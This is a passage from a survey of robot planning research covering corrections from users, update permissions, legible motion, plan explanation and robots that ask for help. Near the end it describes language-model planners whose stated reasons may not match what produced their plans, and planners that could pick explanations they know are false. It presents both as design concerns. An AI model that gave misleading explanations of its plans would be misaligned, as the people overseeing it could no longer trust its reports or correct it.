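This method would miss the door hazard. In a safe demonstration, the robot starts outside with the door shut and ends inside with the door open. The space behind the door is clear both before and after. Because that fact doesn't change, the system leaves it out of the preconditions, and more safe demonstrations won't add it.

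The user therefore has to notice what is missing. Liang and colleagues tested the system with 21 people, and 20 of them, including some with no programming experience, completed all the tasks. The six main tasks took 41 minutes on average. One group received automatically inferred conditions and tended to leave them unchanged, while the other group had to enter the conditions themselves and included everything they thought necessary. The groups took almost the same time overall, so the suggestions saved little work and may have made people less careful. This comparison is tentative because the groups were small and the first five participants all received suggestions.

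In an earlier test, about half the participants expected the robot to account for an occupied space, although its rule did not mention one. Someone who teaches a robot to push doors could easily make the same mistake and assume it will watch out for people.

### Turning loose speech into lasting corrections

Language models make it much easier to turn everyday speech into changes a robot can use. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes a program to control a robot arm. If the robot fails, the user might tell it to grasp a cup from the top. The model then rewrites the program and saves the correction as a short rule or piece of code, which it is given in every later task.

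The researchers tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks, with ten trials of each. After up to five corrections from an expert, it succeeded in 81% of the trials on average. When a vision-language model supplied the corrections instead, it succeeded in 38%. The learned policy π0.5, which received no corrections, succeeded in 36%. π0.5 was better than ARCHITECT at putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket, but it never closed a drawer or folded a cloth.

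In a separate study with six people, saved corrections from one task reduced the corrections needed in a similar task from 4.67 to 0.83 per trial. Three people didn't have to make any. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that users don't have to keep repeating themselves. Bad corrections can last as long as good ones, because the language model receives all the saved corrections each time it writes a program.

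### When the user is wrong or unclear

Research on corrections usually assumes that the user is right. In the pilot study of *QuickLAP* (2025), a method that combines spoken and physical corrections, 12 expert users saw the desired path before they corrected the robot. A study like this measures how well people can communicate a correction they know to be right, but not how often people's corrections are right.

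In *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues showed 31 people videos of three robot errors, including one in which a robot threw away the cutlery with the leftovers. The share of participants who picked the correct remedy from a list was 77%, 83% or 93%, depending on the task. Over 90% agreed that they would trust a robot more if they could modify its behaviour. Being able to correct a robot may therefore increase people's trust in it even when some of their corrections are wrong.

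A robot can instead treat a correction as a claim that may be false. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, describe GAVA, a system that can accept a claim, reject it, inspect the world or ask the speaker. Unlike a closed-world planner, it treats a claim without evidence as unknown. It then compares the expected losses. If π is the probability that the claim is true,

loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim

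loss from rejecting = π × cost of rejecting a true claim

Suppose an operator reports that nobody is behind door1, and such reports are right 95% of the time. With invented losses of 100 for accepting a false report, 10 for rejecting a true one and 2 for looking, which settles the question, the expected loss is 5 for accepting, 9.5 for rejecting and 2 for looking. The robot should look, even though the operator is very probably right. If the loss from accepting a false report were only 10, the expected loss from accepting would be 0.5, and the robot should accept the report.

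Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA on 972 true and false claims about the locations of household objects, in a text-only simulation with no human participants. GAVA judged all of them correctly, but only because it could always find the answer by looking. When it also relied on where objects are usually kept to skip some checks, it made 4 errors in 340 cases. Rules are harder to check than locations because, as with HUME's guesses, what the robot finds at one door is weak evidence about the next.

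Cantrell and colleagues proposed that their robot should detect when an instruction is missing information and ask for it. Software can easily detect that nobody has specified how far to push, because the push action has a distance to fill in. The rule has no similar field for people behind doors, but an open question such as "When should I not do this?" might prompt the operator to think of them.

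Users may also leave things out because they seem obvious. Novices found the language-model system in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) easy to use, but one user was only partly satisfied with a cleaning plan, probably because it lacked two things that were needed for the cleaning but missing from the request.

### Trying an update in simulation

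Another option is to test a change in simulation first. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit a plan that a language model has written for two robot arms and watch the result in a simulated copy of the table. They can check, for instance, whether a bowl will land in a bin or fall off the edge. In a study with 35 people, participants felt more in control with SHRIMP than with a version that hid the plan. Edits change only the individual plan, not the action model, so a bad edit does not automatically affect other tasks.

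Simulation also protects people who take part in experiments. In the user study of *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants gave a robot arm a series of spoken-style corrections but watched the results only in simulation, because some of the compared methods produced erratic movements.

LODGE, a system from Kienle, Arenz and colleagues (2025), tests its action model in simulation. A language model writes each action's preconditions and effects, and LODGE runs the actions to compare the predicted changes with the observed ones. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, LODGE solved 20 of 21 logistics tasks and 13 of 24 household tasks. The same model planning without simulation solved 1 logistics task and 3 household tasks.

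But LODGE can check only the kinds of fact that engineers have connected to the simulator. If the language model invents a new one, such as (clear-behind ?d), LODGE can't test it. Simulation is good at exposing rules that don't work, but the taught door rule is dangerous because it usually works. It would pass the simulation unless somebody had placed a simulated person behind the door.

### Who may change what

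None of these checks determines who should be allowed to update the robot. A hospital robot may hear instructions from nurses, patients, visitors and a television. As with a language model's additions, new restrictions need less control than new options, so a reasonable policy might look like this:

| Update | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| Stop, or keep out of a room for now | Anyone nearby |
| Report a fact | Anyone, with a check if safety depends on it |
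| Add or change a goal | Staff who direct the robot's work |
| Add an action or remove a precondition | A trained operator, after a test |
| Lift a safety constraint | The person responsible for the robot's safety |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. If the door rule requires (clear-behind ?d), a visitor can enable the push just by reporting that nobody is behind door1. Permissions therefore have to depend on both an update's type and what it makes possible. Staff should also review restrictions from strangers, since a visitor could use one to keep the robot from delivering medicine.

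The robot also has to check who is speaking. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, so a badge or login is better evidence, but it takes longer to check. In a rescue, strict permissions could lead to deaths if the only authorised operator is out of reach and no one else can tell the robot that the doors have unlatched.

Two people with the same authority may also disagree. Suppose one nurse tells the robot to keep out of room 4, and another sends it there with medicine. If the robot follows the latest instruction, the second nurse may override a warning she never heard. If it obeys the restriction, the patient may go without the medicine. A planner that uses rewards could weigh the two requests, but people who set their own rewards have a reason to set them high. The robot should at least tell the second nurse about the first instruction, so that the two nurses can decide.

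Undoing an update requires a record of what it replaced. Frasca and colleagues' system keeps the original action if an edit changes its preconditions or effects, but otherwise overwrites it. Overwriting can cause problems when other tasks use the same action. In their example, a user teaches a robot to lower its arms after a squat, which spoils a longer exercise that requires the arms to stay up. At least 90% of their participants wanted a warning when a change might affect other behaviour.

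Some updates should also expire. In Sharma and colleagues' system, constraints stay in force permanently, while an intermediate goal ends once the robot reaches it. The doors unlatch when the alarm goes off, so the door rule should apply only while they stay unlatched, but the operator didn't include that condition. In general, new permissions should probably expire unless someone renews them, whereas safety restrictions should stay until someone lifts them, because a hazard such as a gas leak may outlast a preset time limit. Old restrictions will then accumulate, so someone has to review them before they close off too much of the building to the robot.

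## Explaining plans and behaving predictably

A user can correct a robot only if she notices that its plan is wrong, and bystanders can keep out of its way only if they can tell what it will do next. Designers can make a robot behave as people expect or, when that isn't possible, have it explain its plan. An explanation can also help people correct the robot, because a person who rejects it may have found an error in the robot's model.

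### Predictable, legible and explicable behaviour

Researchers distinguish three properties, which are easy to confuse:

| Property | What the observer already knows | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The robot's goal | Foresee how the robot will reach it |
| Legible | What the robot has done so far | Infer its goal |
| Explicable | The goal and the plan | Recognise the plan as one she would have expected |

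Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled the first two mathematically and confirmed in experiments that they can conflict. Their models assume that people expect a robot to be efficient, so the most predictable motion is the one with the lowest cost. For an arm reaching across a table, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, used the cost

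*C*[*ξ*] = ½ ∫ |*ξ′*(*t*)|² d*t*

where *ξ* is the movement and *ξ′*(*t*) its velocity at time *t*. If all movements take equally long, this favours short, smooth ones.

Legibility also requires a model of how the observer guesses the goal. The probability that she assigns to a goal *G*, after seeing part of the movement, is proportional to

*P*(*G*) × exp(−[cost so far + *V*(here, *G*) − *V*(start, *G*)])

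*P*(*G*) is the probability the observer gave goal *G* beforehand, and *V* is the cost of the lowest-cost path from a point to *G*. The term in square brackets is the extra cost of the detour the robot would be making if it were heading for *G*. A larger detour makes the goal less likely. The most legible movement gives the true goal the highest average probability, with more weight on the early part, when the observer knows least.

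Suppose the search robot is in a lobby, 8 metres from a wall with two doors 3 metres apart. It starts opposite the midpoint between them and is heading for the right-hand door. It can drive straight there, or it can first veer 45 degrees to the right. Taking distance in metres as the cost, and both doors as equally likely at first, the formula gives these figures after 4 metres:

| Route | Distance left to right door | Distance left to left door | Probability of right door | Total length |
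|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4.1 m | 4.6 m | 62% | 8.1 m |
| Veering right | 5.3 m | 6.7 m | 80% | 9.3 m |

The second route is legible but not predictable. It reveals the goal sooner, but someone who already knew the goal would expect a straight line. A robot should exaggerate like this only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that beyond a certain deviation, the motion confused people and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

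Dragan and colleagues tested whether legibility helps in practice by having 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the order significantly sooner, partly because some looked back to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well.

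A standard motion planner, which only had to reach the cup without a collision, did much worse than either. This kind of planner chooses its paths partly at random, and the researchers deliberately used its least legible ones. One participant complained that the robot "tricked me". Participants were still willing to work while the arm was moving, and the researchers suggest they may have trusted a laboratory robot too much. A person's comfort around a robot is therefore poor evidence that they can tell what it will do.

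### When a whole plan looks wrong

Explicability matters more for task plans than for single movements, because people's expectations of a plan depend on much more than distance. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) introduced explicability to task planning in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. They warned that a robot that behaves unexpectedly can burden people mentally and may put them at risk.

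*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) points out that an explicable plan can still be unpredictable. Suppose a robot must search three rooms in a row, 10 metres apart, and starts outside the middle one. It can search them in four equally short orders: 1-2-3, 3-2-1, 2-1-3 or 2-3-1. An observer would find any of these reasonable. If the robot searches room 2 first, she can't tell which way it will go next, but if it drives to room 1 first, only 1-2-3 remains. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) turns this into a rule for predictable planning, in which the robot chooses the next action that leaves the fewest ways the observer could expect it to complete the plan. Following the rule doesn't lengthen the drive in this example, because all four orders take 30 metres.

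An inexplicable plan can make people think a working robot is broken. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) includes this suspicion in its model of the observer. The observer considers one or more accounts of how the robot works, plus the possibility that she doesn't understand it at all, for instance because it has malfunctioned. The behaviour's explicability is proportional to the total probability she gives to those accounts.

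For example, a supervisor sees the search robot drive past the open door1 and enter room1 by door2. It does this because another operator has reported the raised threshold at door1, but the supervisor hasn't heard about that. With invented numbers, suppose she starts with a 5% suspicion that the robot is faulty, and would expect a working robot to pass an open door 1% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. Her suspicion then rises to

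0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 51%

She may well press the stop button. The robot could avoid this by doing what she expects, but then it would get stuck on the threshold, so explaining its plan is the better option here.

### "Why this and not that?"

To find out what people want explained, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why". About 90% of all the questions were contrastive, meaning they compared something in the plan with an alternative. People most often asked why the plan included a particular action (75 questions).

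Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by making the planner try the alternative. Take the medic who is waiting at outside-room1 for the robot's signal after the search. Because door1 is shut, the robot plans to use door2 and finish at hall-end. She asks why it won't come back to her first. The system then goes through four stages:

1. It identifies the alternative, which is that the robot comes back to outside-room1 after the search.
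2. It turns this into a constraint on the plan.
3. It adds the constraint to a copy of the planning problem. One way is to add a fact, "returned", which becomes true only when the robot moves to outside-room1 after searching room1, and to make this fact a goal.
4. It solves the new problem and shows both plans side by side, with the differences and costs.

The medic learns that the robot's model contained no reason to come back, rather than a reason to avoid her, and that coming back takes two more moves. If she thinks the signal is worth the extra moves, her question serves as a correction. The robot can use the new plan immediately, because any plan that solves the restricted problem also solves the original one.

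She might also ask why the robot doesn't use door1. The system searches for a plan that enters by door1 and finds none, because the door is shut and the robot has no action for opening it. If she sees that the robot's arm could push the door open, she has found a gap in the action model, but this method can't fill it because it only adds restrictions.

The answers also depend on how good the planner is. An alternative may look worse only because the planner hasn't found the best version of it, and if the planner runs out of time, the user doesn't learn whether the alternative is possible. The planner also needs to be fast, because people won't wait long for an answer in conversation. Krarup and colleagues tested randomly generated questions on problems from planning competitions. The median increase in planning time was below 4 seconds for every problem, but the largest increase was almost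 two minutes.

Krarup and colleagues report that when engineers used a planner to automate drilling, users at first asked mostly about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they trusted it, they asked about particular actions. That order seems sensible, because comparing two plans is of little use if the model behind both is wrong.

### Correcting the person's model

A plan often looks wrong because the person and the robot have different models of the world. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, proposed that an explanation should remove only the differences that matter. Their example is the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. A person who doesn't know this sees the tucking as a waste of time. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a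 tucked arm, which is a single fact about the action model.

In general, let *M* be the person's model and *E* a set of changes to it, each of which brings it closer to the robot's. *E* is a complete explanation of plan *π* if

cost of *π* in (*M* + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M* + *E*)

With these changes, no other plan looks better to the person than the robot's. The system searches for the smallest set of changes that achieves this by trying single changes, then pairs, and so on.

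Suppose the search robot has learned to push doors, and its new operator doesn't know this. Door1 is shut and room1 has no other door. The robot plans to push through door1, search the room and finish at hall-end. In the operator's model, the robot can't get in at all. The two models differ in four ways:

| In the robot's model only | In the smallest explanation? | In an explanation that later updates can't undermine? |
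|---|---|---|
| Pushing a shut door takes the robot into the room | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing leaves the door open | Yes | Yes |
| Pushing requires a clear space behind the door | No | No |
| A rescue worker has confirmed that the space behind door1 is clear | No | Yes |

The operator needs the first fact to understand how the robot gets in, and the second to understand how it gets out. Once she has both, the robot's plan is the best one in her model, so the smallest explanation contains only these two facts.

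But suppose she later learns that pushing requires a clear space. She hasn't heard the rescue worker's report that the space is clear, so the plan looks wrong to her again. Chakraborti and colleagues noticed this problem with the Fetch and defined a second kind of explanation, which stays complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. Here, that explanation must also include the rescue worker's report.

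Neither explanation is quite enough for safety, because both leave out the rule that the robot may push only if the space behind the door is clear. They omit it because the plan makes sense without it. An operator who doesn't know this rule can't notice when another robot lacks it, or when the report it depends on is out of date. Designers should probably include safety preconditions in every explanation of a dangerous action, even though this makes the explanations longer.

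The smallest explanations were often much shorter than a full list of differences. They contained one to three of ten differences on two of the three benchmark domains that Chakraborti and colleagues tested, and four or five of five on the third. Finding them can be slow, because ten differences can be combined into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

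The method also assumes, unrealistically, that the system knows the person's model and that she can find the best plan in it as reliably as a planner can. Still, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), reports that participants in user studies could judge plans correctly from such explanations. It also reports that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory, so the smallest set of changes isn't always the most helpful.

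### When the person's model is the right one

Suppose the robot's model, like the version the operator first taught it, doesn't require the space behind a door to be clear before the robot pushes it. A rescue worker takes that requirement for granted. The robot plans to push door1, and the worker objects because nobody has checked behind it.

The same search finds the difference between the two models, but using it as before would produce a dangerous explanation. To make its plan look right to her, the robot would remove the precondition from her model and tell her that pushing doesn't require a clear space. This accurately describes the robot's rule, but somebody needs to correct that rule. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the person may negotiate a change to the robot's model instead of accepting the explanation.

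The search can find a disagreement but can't determine who is right, so the system should present this kind of difference as a question, such as "Pushing does not currently require a clear space behind the door. Should it?" If the answer is yes, the robot adds the precondition and uses a different plan until someone confirms that the space is clear.

If the person's model contains a restriction that the robot's lacks, she may know of a hazard, so in the meantime the robot should hold off if waiting is safe. If the robot's model has the extra restriction, she may just be unaware of it, so the robot should start by explaining it.

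### Explaining changes and failures

After an unexpected event, people need to know what went wrong and what the robot will do about it. *REX* (2024) separates three things that an explanation of an automatic repair can include: what kind of conflict occurred, why it occurred, and why the robot chose this repair. If door1 shuts and the robot changes its route, a full explanation would be that the robot can't use door1, because it has shut, and will use door2, because that is the only other way in. The medic at door1 would also need to know that the robot will no longer pass her after the search, which she would not learn from an explanation of the cause alone.

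The REX experiment measured trust and satisfaction, as many studies of explanation do. In the study of SHRIMP, the system that lets users edit a robot's plan, participants rated the version with a visible plan as significantly more transparent than the one without. Schroder and colleagues report that some participants used the listed steps to work out how their own instructions had gone wrong. Such ratings are useful, but people can be satisfied with an explanation and still misjudge the robot. For safety, it is more informative to test whether they can predict what will happen or choose the right remedy.

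*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) tested the second of these with non-experts and a robot that picks up and places objects. Some explanations named only the failed action, while others included the context of the failure. People given the context chose the correct recovery significantly more often than those told only the action or given no explanation. In the corridor example, a helper who knows only that the robot failed to enter room1 might open the door wider, but if she is also told about the raised threshold, she can lay down a ramp.

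The robot can provide this context only if it has identified the cause. A monitor like PLANEX detects that the robot is still outside but has no representation of a threshold. A confident wrong diagnosis could be worse than none. When the cause is unknown, the message should include what the robot observed, such as wheels turning without forward movement, so that the helper can work it out.

In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) ran a larger experiment on prediction, asking 93 people whether various robot plans would succeed. Participants saw either a video of the robot's 3D map or a simulation of the plan. One plan had a one-armed robot pick up a mug and then open a fridge, which is easy for a person but impossible for a robot whose only hand is full. For plans that failed because of an unmet precondition like this, the simulation significantly improved accuracy, by up to 18%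 on average.

This improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulation could display an error message when a precondition failed, so participants sometimes only had to read it. The improvement wasn't significant for plans in which every action worked but the result might be wrong. These plans are closer to the silent failures that a robot's own checks miss, where a person's judgment would be most valuable.

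### Whether the stated reason is the real one

The main objection to robots that explain themselves is that when a robot plans with a language model, the reason it gives for a plan may not describe what produced the plan. If a user asks why the robot will use door2, it might answer that door1 is shut, even though it would have used door2 anyway. The user may then open door1 and wait there while the robot still goes through door2.

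In text-only tests, a hint in the prompt can change a language model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. We can't infer from those tests how often the same thing happens in robots, which also plan from camera images and changing scenes. Designers can test their own robot by changing only the stated cause of its plan. For example, if the robot's stated reason for choosing door2 is that door1 is shut, they can open door1 and run the planner again. If the robot still chooses door2, the shut door was at best one of several reasons. They would need to repeat the test across many situations, because one result is weak evidence about other plans.

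An explicit action model allows a stronger reply, because people can check an explanation against the model. In their survey, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati define an explanation partly as something that should enable the person to verify that the planner's solution is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a program can explain why the robot pushes door1 by tracing how the push serves the goal. The push puts the robot in room1, where it must be to carry out the search, which is part of the goal. A separate program can confirm each link. It can also remove the push from the model and check whether a plan still exists.

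This works even if a language model wrote the plan. The robot can ignore the language model's stated reasons and use the action model to check the steps and compute an explanation. This explanation justifies the plan but doesn't describe how the language model arrived at it. The justification is usually what matters for deciding whether to let the robot proceed.

There are several limits to this reply:

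- An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong. The chain of reasons for pushing door1 is just as valid if somebody is lying behind it.
- In systems such as COWP, a language model writes some of the preconditions and effects. A checker can confirm that the plan follows from a rule, but not why the language model proposed the rule or whether it is true.
- A planner can also produce false explanations deliberately. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that if the changes to a person's model don't have to agree with the robot's, the planner can choose ones that it "knows are not true". An independent checker therefore needs access to the robot's actual model.
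- A learned policy has no action model to check against, so an explanation of its movements needs some other kind of evidence.

### Does frequent replanning make a robot harder to foresee?

Frequent replanning probably makes a robot harder to predict, other things being equal. Suppose each step of a plan has an independent 10% chance of changing before the robot reaches it. Someone who has seen the plan can then correctly predict the next five steps only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the chance is 2%, this rises to about 90%. The tea experiment suggests that erratic movement slows people down, but it compared types of motion, not how often the robot replanned, so it doesn't measure the size of this effect.

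Replanning is most confusing when people can't see its cause, such as a small change in an estimated cost or an instruction that somebody else gave by radio. By contrast, if door1 slams shut in front of the supervisor, she expects the robot to change its route.

Ignoring small improvements should reduce the effect. For example, suppose a robot estimates that one corridor will take 40 seconds and another 41, and the estimates fluctuate by 2 seconds. If it always takes the faster one, it may turn around repeatedly. If it switches only to save at least 5 seconds, it stays on course and loses very little time. This threshold should apply only to optional changes, never to one that avoids a collision. Plan repair also helps because it keeps more of the plan that people have already seen.

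Another option is to let a person decide. Shaikh and Goodrich's *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning* describes a robot that stops when it has a possible new path and displays it next to the current one so the user can choose. The paper compares three triggers: a regular time interval, a mismatch between the current path and the balance of speed, stealth and safety the user asked for, and a new path that goes around obstacles a different way. The last two seem better for keeping a robot predictable, because they draw attention to changes a person would notice or care about. But the user has to be available, and stopping isn't always safe.

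When nobody can approve a change of plan, the robot can announce the change before acting and make its new goal especially clear from its first movements afterward. An announcement is most useful to people who are relying on the old plan. If a hospital robot announced every small detour to everyone, people would soon stop listening.

Updating a planner also changes the robot's behavior for people who don't know about the update. A nurse who returns from a week's leave may expect the robot to stop at shut doors, when a colleague has since taught it to push them. Model reconciliation could help, and the person's model is easier to estimate here than in other cases. The system could record every update, assume that the nurse's model dates from her last shift, and tell her about the few later changes that affect the robot's work near her. Patients and visitors have no last shift to use as a baseline,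 so the robot should make its intention obvious to them on the spot, for instance by stopping in front of a shut door and sounding a warning before it pushes.

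## Robots that recognise their limits and ask for help

A robot that stops at a shut door because it may not be able to open it needs an estimate of its own abilities. Researchers sometimes call this self-awareness, meaning only that the robot can accurately estimate what it can do in its present situation. The term does not imply consciousness. A robot with a good estimate can ask for help before it fails, while a person can still intervene.

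Designers need to ask separately whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the plan will succeed, and whether the robot's estimate of success is reliable in this situation. Suppose the search robot has pushed 100 wooden doors and 95 of them opened. Pushing may also work on an unfamiliar glass door, but it will fail on a familiar-looking wooden door that has a chair wedged behind it. And if a flood has swollen all the wood in the building, the 95% figure is out of date, even though the doors look much the same. A check for unfamiliar images would flag only the glass door.

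*Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains* (Ho, 2026) makes a related distinction between two kinds of failure detection. Failure classification identifies failures that the robot has met before and can recover from. Anomaly detection flags departures from normal operation without needing examples of failure. Ho argues that a robot needs both because it should respond properly to common failures but can't be trained on every possible one. Checking a plan's remaining conditions, as PLANEX did, is not a substitute for these methods because it assumes that the action model is correct.

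### Learning how much autonomy to use

A robot can learn how competent it is from how people react to it. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, a 2020 paper, gives a robot four levels of autonomy: a person does the job, the robot asks for approval before acting, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it, or the robot acts alone. The robot learns which level suits each situation from people's approvals, refusals and overrides.

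*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) sets out the planning problem. The planner chooses a level *l* together with each action *a*, and looks for the lowest expected cost under one condition:

in state *s*, use (*a*, *l*) only if *l* is in *κ*(*s*, *a*)

Here *κ* is the autonomy profile, which lists the levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking for approval has a cost of 3, while pushing a door under supervision has a cost of 1 for the operator's attention, plus 20 if she overrides the robot. If she objects to 30% of pushes, a supervised push has an average cost of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, so the robot should ask. If she objects to only 5%, the average is 2, so the robot should push while she watches. It still can't push unsupervised unless the profile allows that.

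Feedback can also reveal a gap in the model. If the operator approves some pushes and overrides others, even though the planner represents the doors identically, the model probably lacks a feature she can see, such as which way each door opens. The 2020 follow-up uses such inconsistencies to find the missing feature.

The main weakness is that the robot learns what its operator will tolerate, which may differ from what it can do safely. An operator who never thinks about people lying behind doors will approve every push, and the robot's estimate of its competence will rise with each approval. A nervous operator has the opposite effect. The original model was also limited to a single operator whose behaviour doesn't change. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extended it to several operators, so that a robot can learn separate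 tolerances for the night shift and the day shift.

### Beliefs and intentions that people can inspect

In *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher (2020) put the robot's key decisions in a separate program, an "agent", written in explicit symbols, whereas competence learned from feedback is a set of statistics. The agent has beliefs, such as "door1 is shut" or "my arm is not working", and intentions, such as "push door1". An engineer can read both while the robot runs. If the agent comes to believe that the arm has failed, it can drop plans that need the arm and choose others.

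Because the decisions are symbolic, a program called a model checker can explore all the choices the agent could make and test a rule such as this one:

always: if the agent believes that someone is behind door1, it does not intend to push door1

If the rule can fail, the model checker produces an example of how. Model checking is stronger than testing, which covers only the cases that somebody tried. But it checks the agent's choices and doesn't establish that its beliefs are true. If the camera misses the person, the agent never forms the belief that a person is there, and it can push the door without breaking the rule. The approach therefore lets people check a robot's reasons, but it doesn't show how far to trust the robot's perception, which in most modern robots depends on a neural network.

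### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Language-model planners made the problem more urgent because they often give wrong answers with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a system built at Princeton and Google DeepMind. It was the first clear case of a language-model planner that combines asking for help with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. KnowNo adds E, "an option not listed here". It then prompts the model to pick the right letter and uses the probability the model assigns to each letter as its confidence in that option.

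These confidences may be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for them with a method called conformal prediction. With 400 calibration cases and an error target of 15%, it works like this:

1. Collect 400 situations of the kind the robot will meet, and have a person mark the correct next step in each.
2. Give each situation a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step. A high score means that the model did badly.
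3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number ⌈(400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15)⌉ = ⌈340.85⌉ = 341. Call this score *q*.
4. In a new situation, keep every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, do it. Otherwise, ask a person.

If the 341st smallest score is 0.8, for example, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it keeps both and asks for help. It goes ahead with the plastic bowl if the values are 0.90 and 0.06, because only that option remains.

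The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new situation is drawn in the same way as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. The robot drops the correct option only if the new score is among the 60 largest, which has a probability of 60/401, or just under 15%. This holds however good or bad the language model is. A worse model produces higher scores, which raise the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

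The 85% success rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and some sets can give a lower rate. With the 341st score as the threshold, about one set in a hundred would give a success rate below roughly 81%. Ren and colleagues therefore used a slightly stricter threshold, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target.

If each step of a five-step plan independently had an 85% chance of being right, the whole plan would be right only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). KnowNo therefore scores each calibration plan by the model's lowest confidence in any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

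### What the guarantee delivered

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options until their combined confidence reaches a fixed threshold, and with a robot that never asked. They tuned Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo did.

| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
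|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans in both tests. However, it completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks, because its guarantee covers the choice of step and not whether the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and that the person always answers correctly. The robot asked for help often, with at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials.

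An error target of 15% is also far too high for anything dangerous, and lowering it takes more data. For an error target *ε*, conformal prediction needs at least 1/*ε* − 1 calibration cases. With fewer, the robot keeps every option and always asks for help. A target of one error in 1,000 requires 999 cases, and one in 100,000 requires 99,999. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling 99,999 at that rate would take about 375 hours. Conformal prediction also counts all errors equally, whether the robot fetches the wrong soda or microwaves a metal bowl.

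Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, looked more closely at when KnowNo asked. Their own method stores explanations, written by a language model, of why a person's chosen answers were right, and gives the planner the three most relevant ones for each new task. They tested both systems with GPT-4 on 200 household instructions, some of them hazardous, with a target of 85%:

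| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, with conformal prediction | Introspective, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included what the user wanted | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked when the instruction was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0% |
| Overconfident or wrong when it did not ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Went ahead with an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The third row shows how easily people could misread the guarantee. An 85% success rate is an average over all the tasks, including those in which the robot asked for help. A bystander would want to know how often the robot is right when it acts without asking, which the 85% figure does not measure.

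The version without conformal prediction did best on every measure, but it has no guarantee. A designer therefore has to choose between better performance in one set of tests and a proven guarantee that rests on assumptions. On a set of purely safety-critical instructions, KnowNo's list of options contained an unsafe one 64% of the time. In those cases, safety depended on the person who answered the robot's question.

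Later work has mostly tried to make robots ask fewer questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model with a penalty for keeping a wrong option alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world, with a target of 95%, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training and every step before any training. It completed about half of its missions without help.

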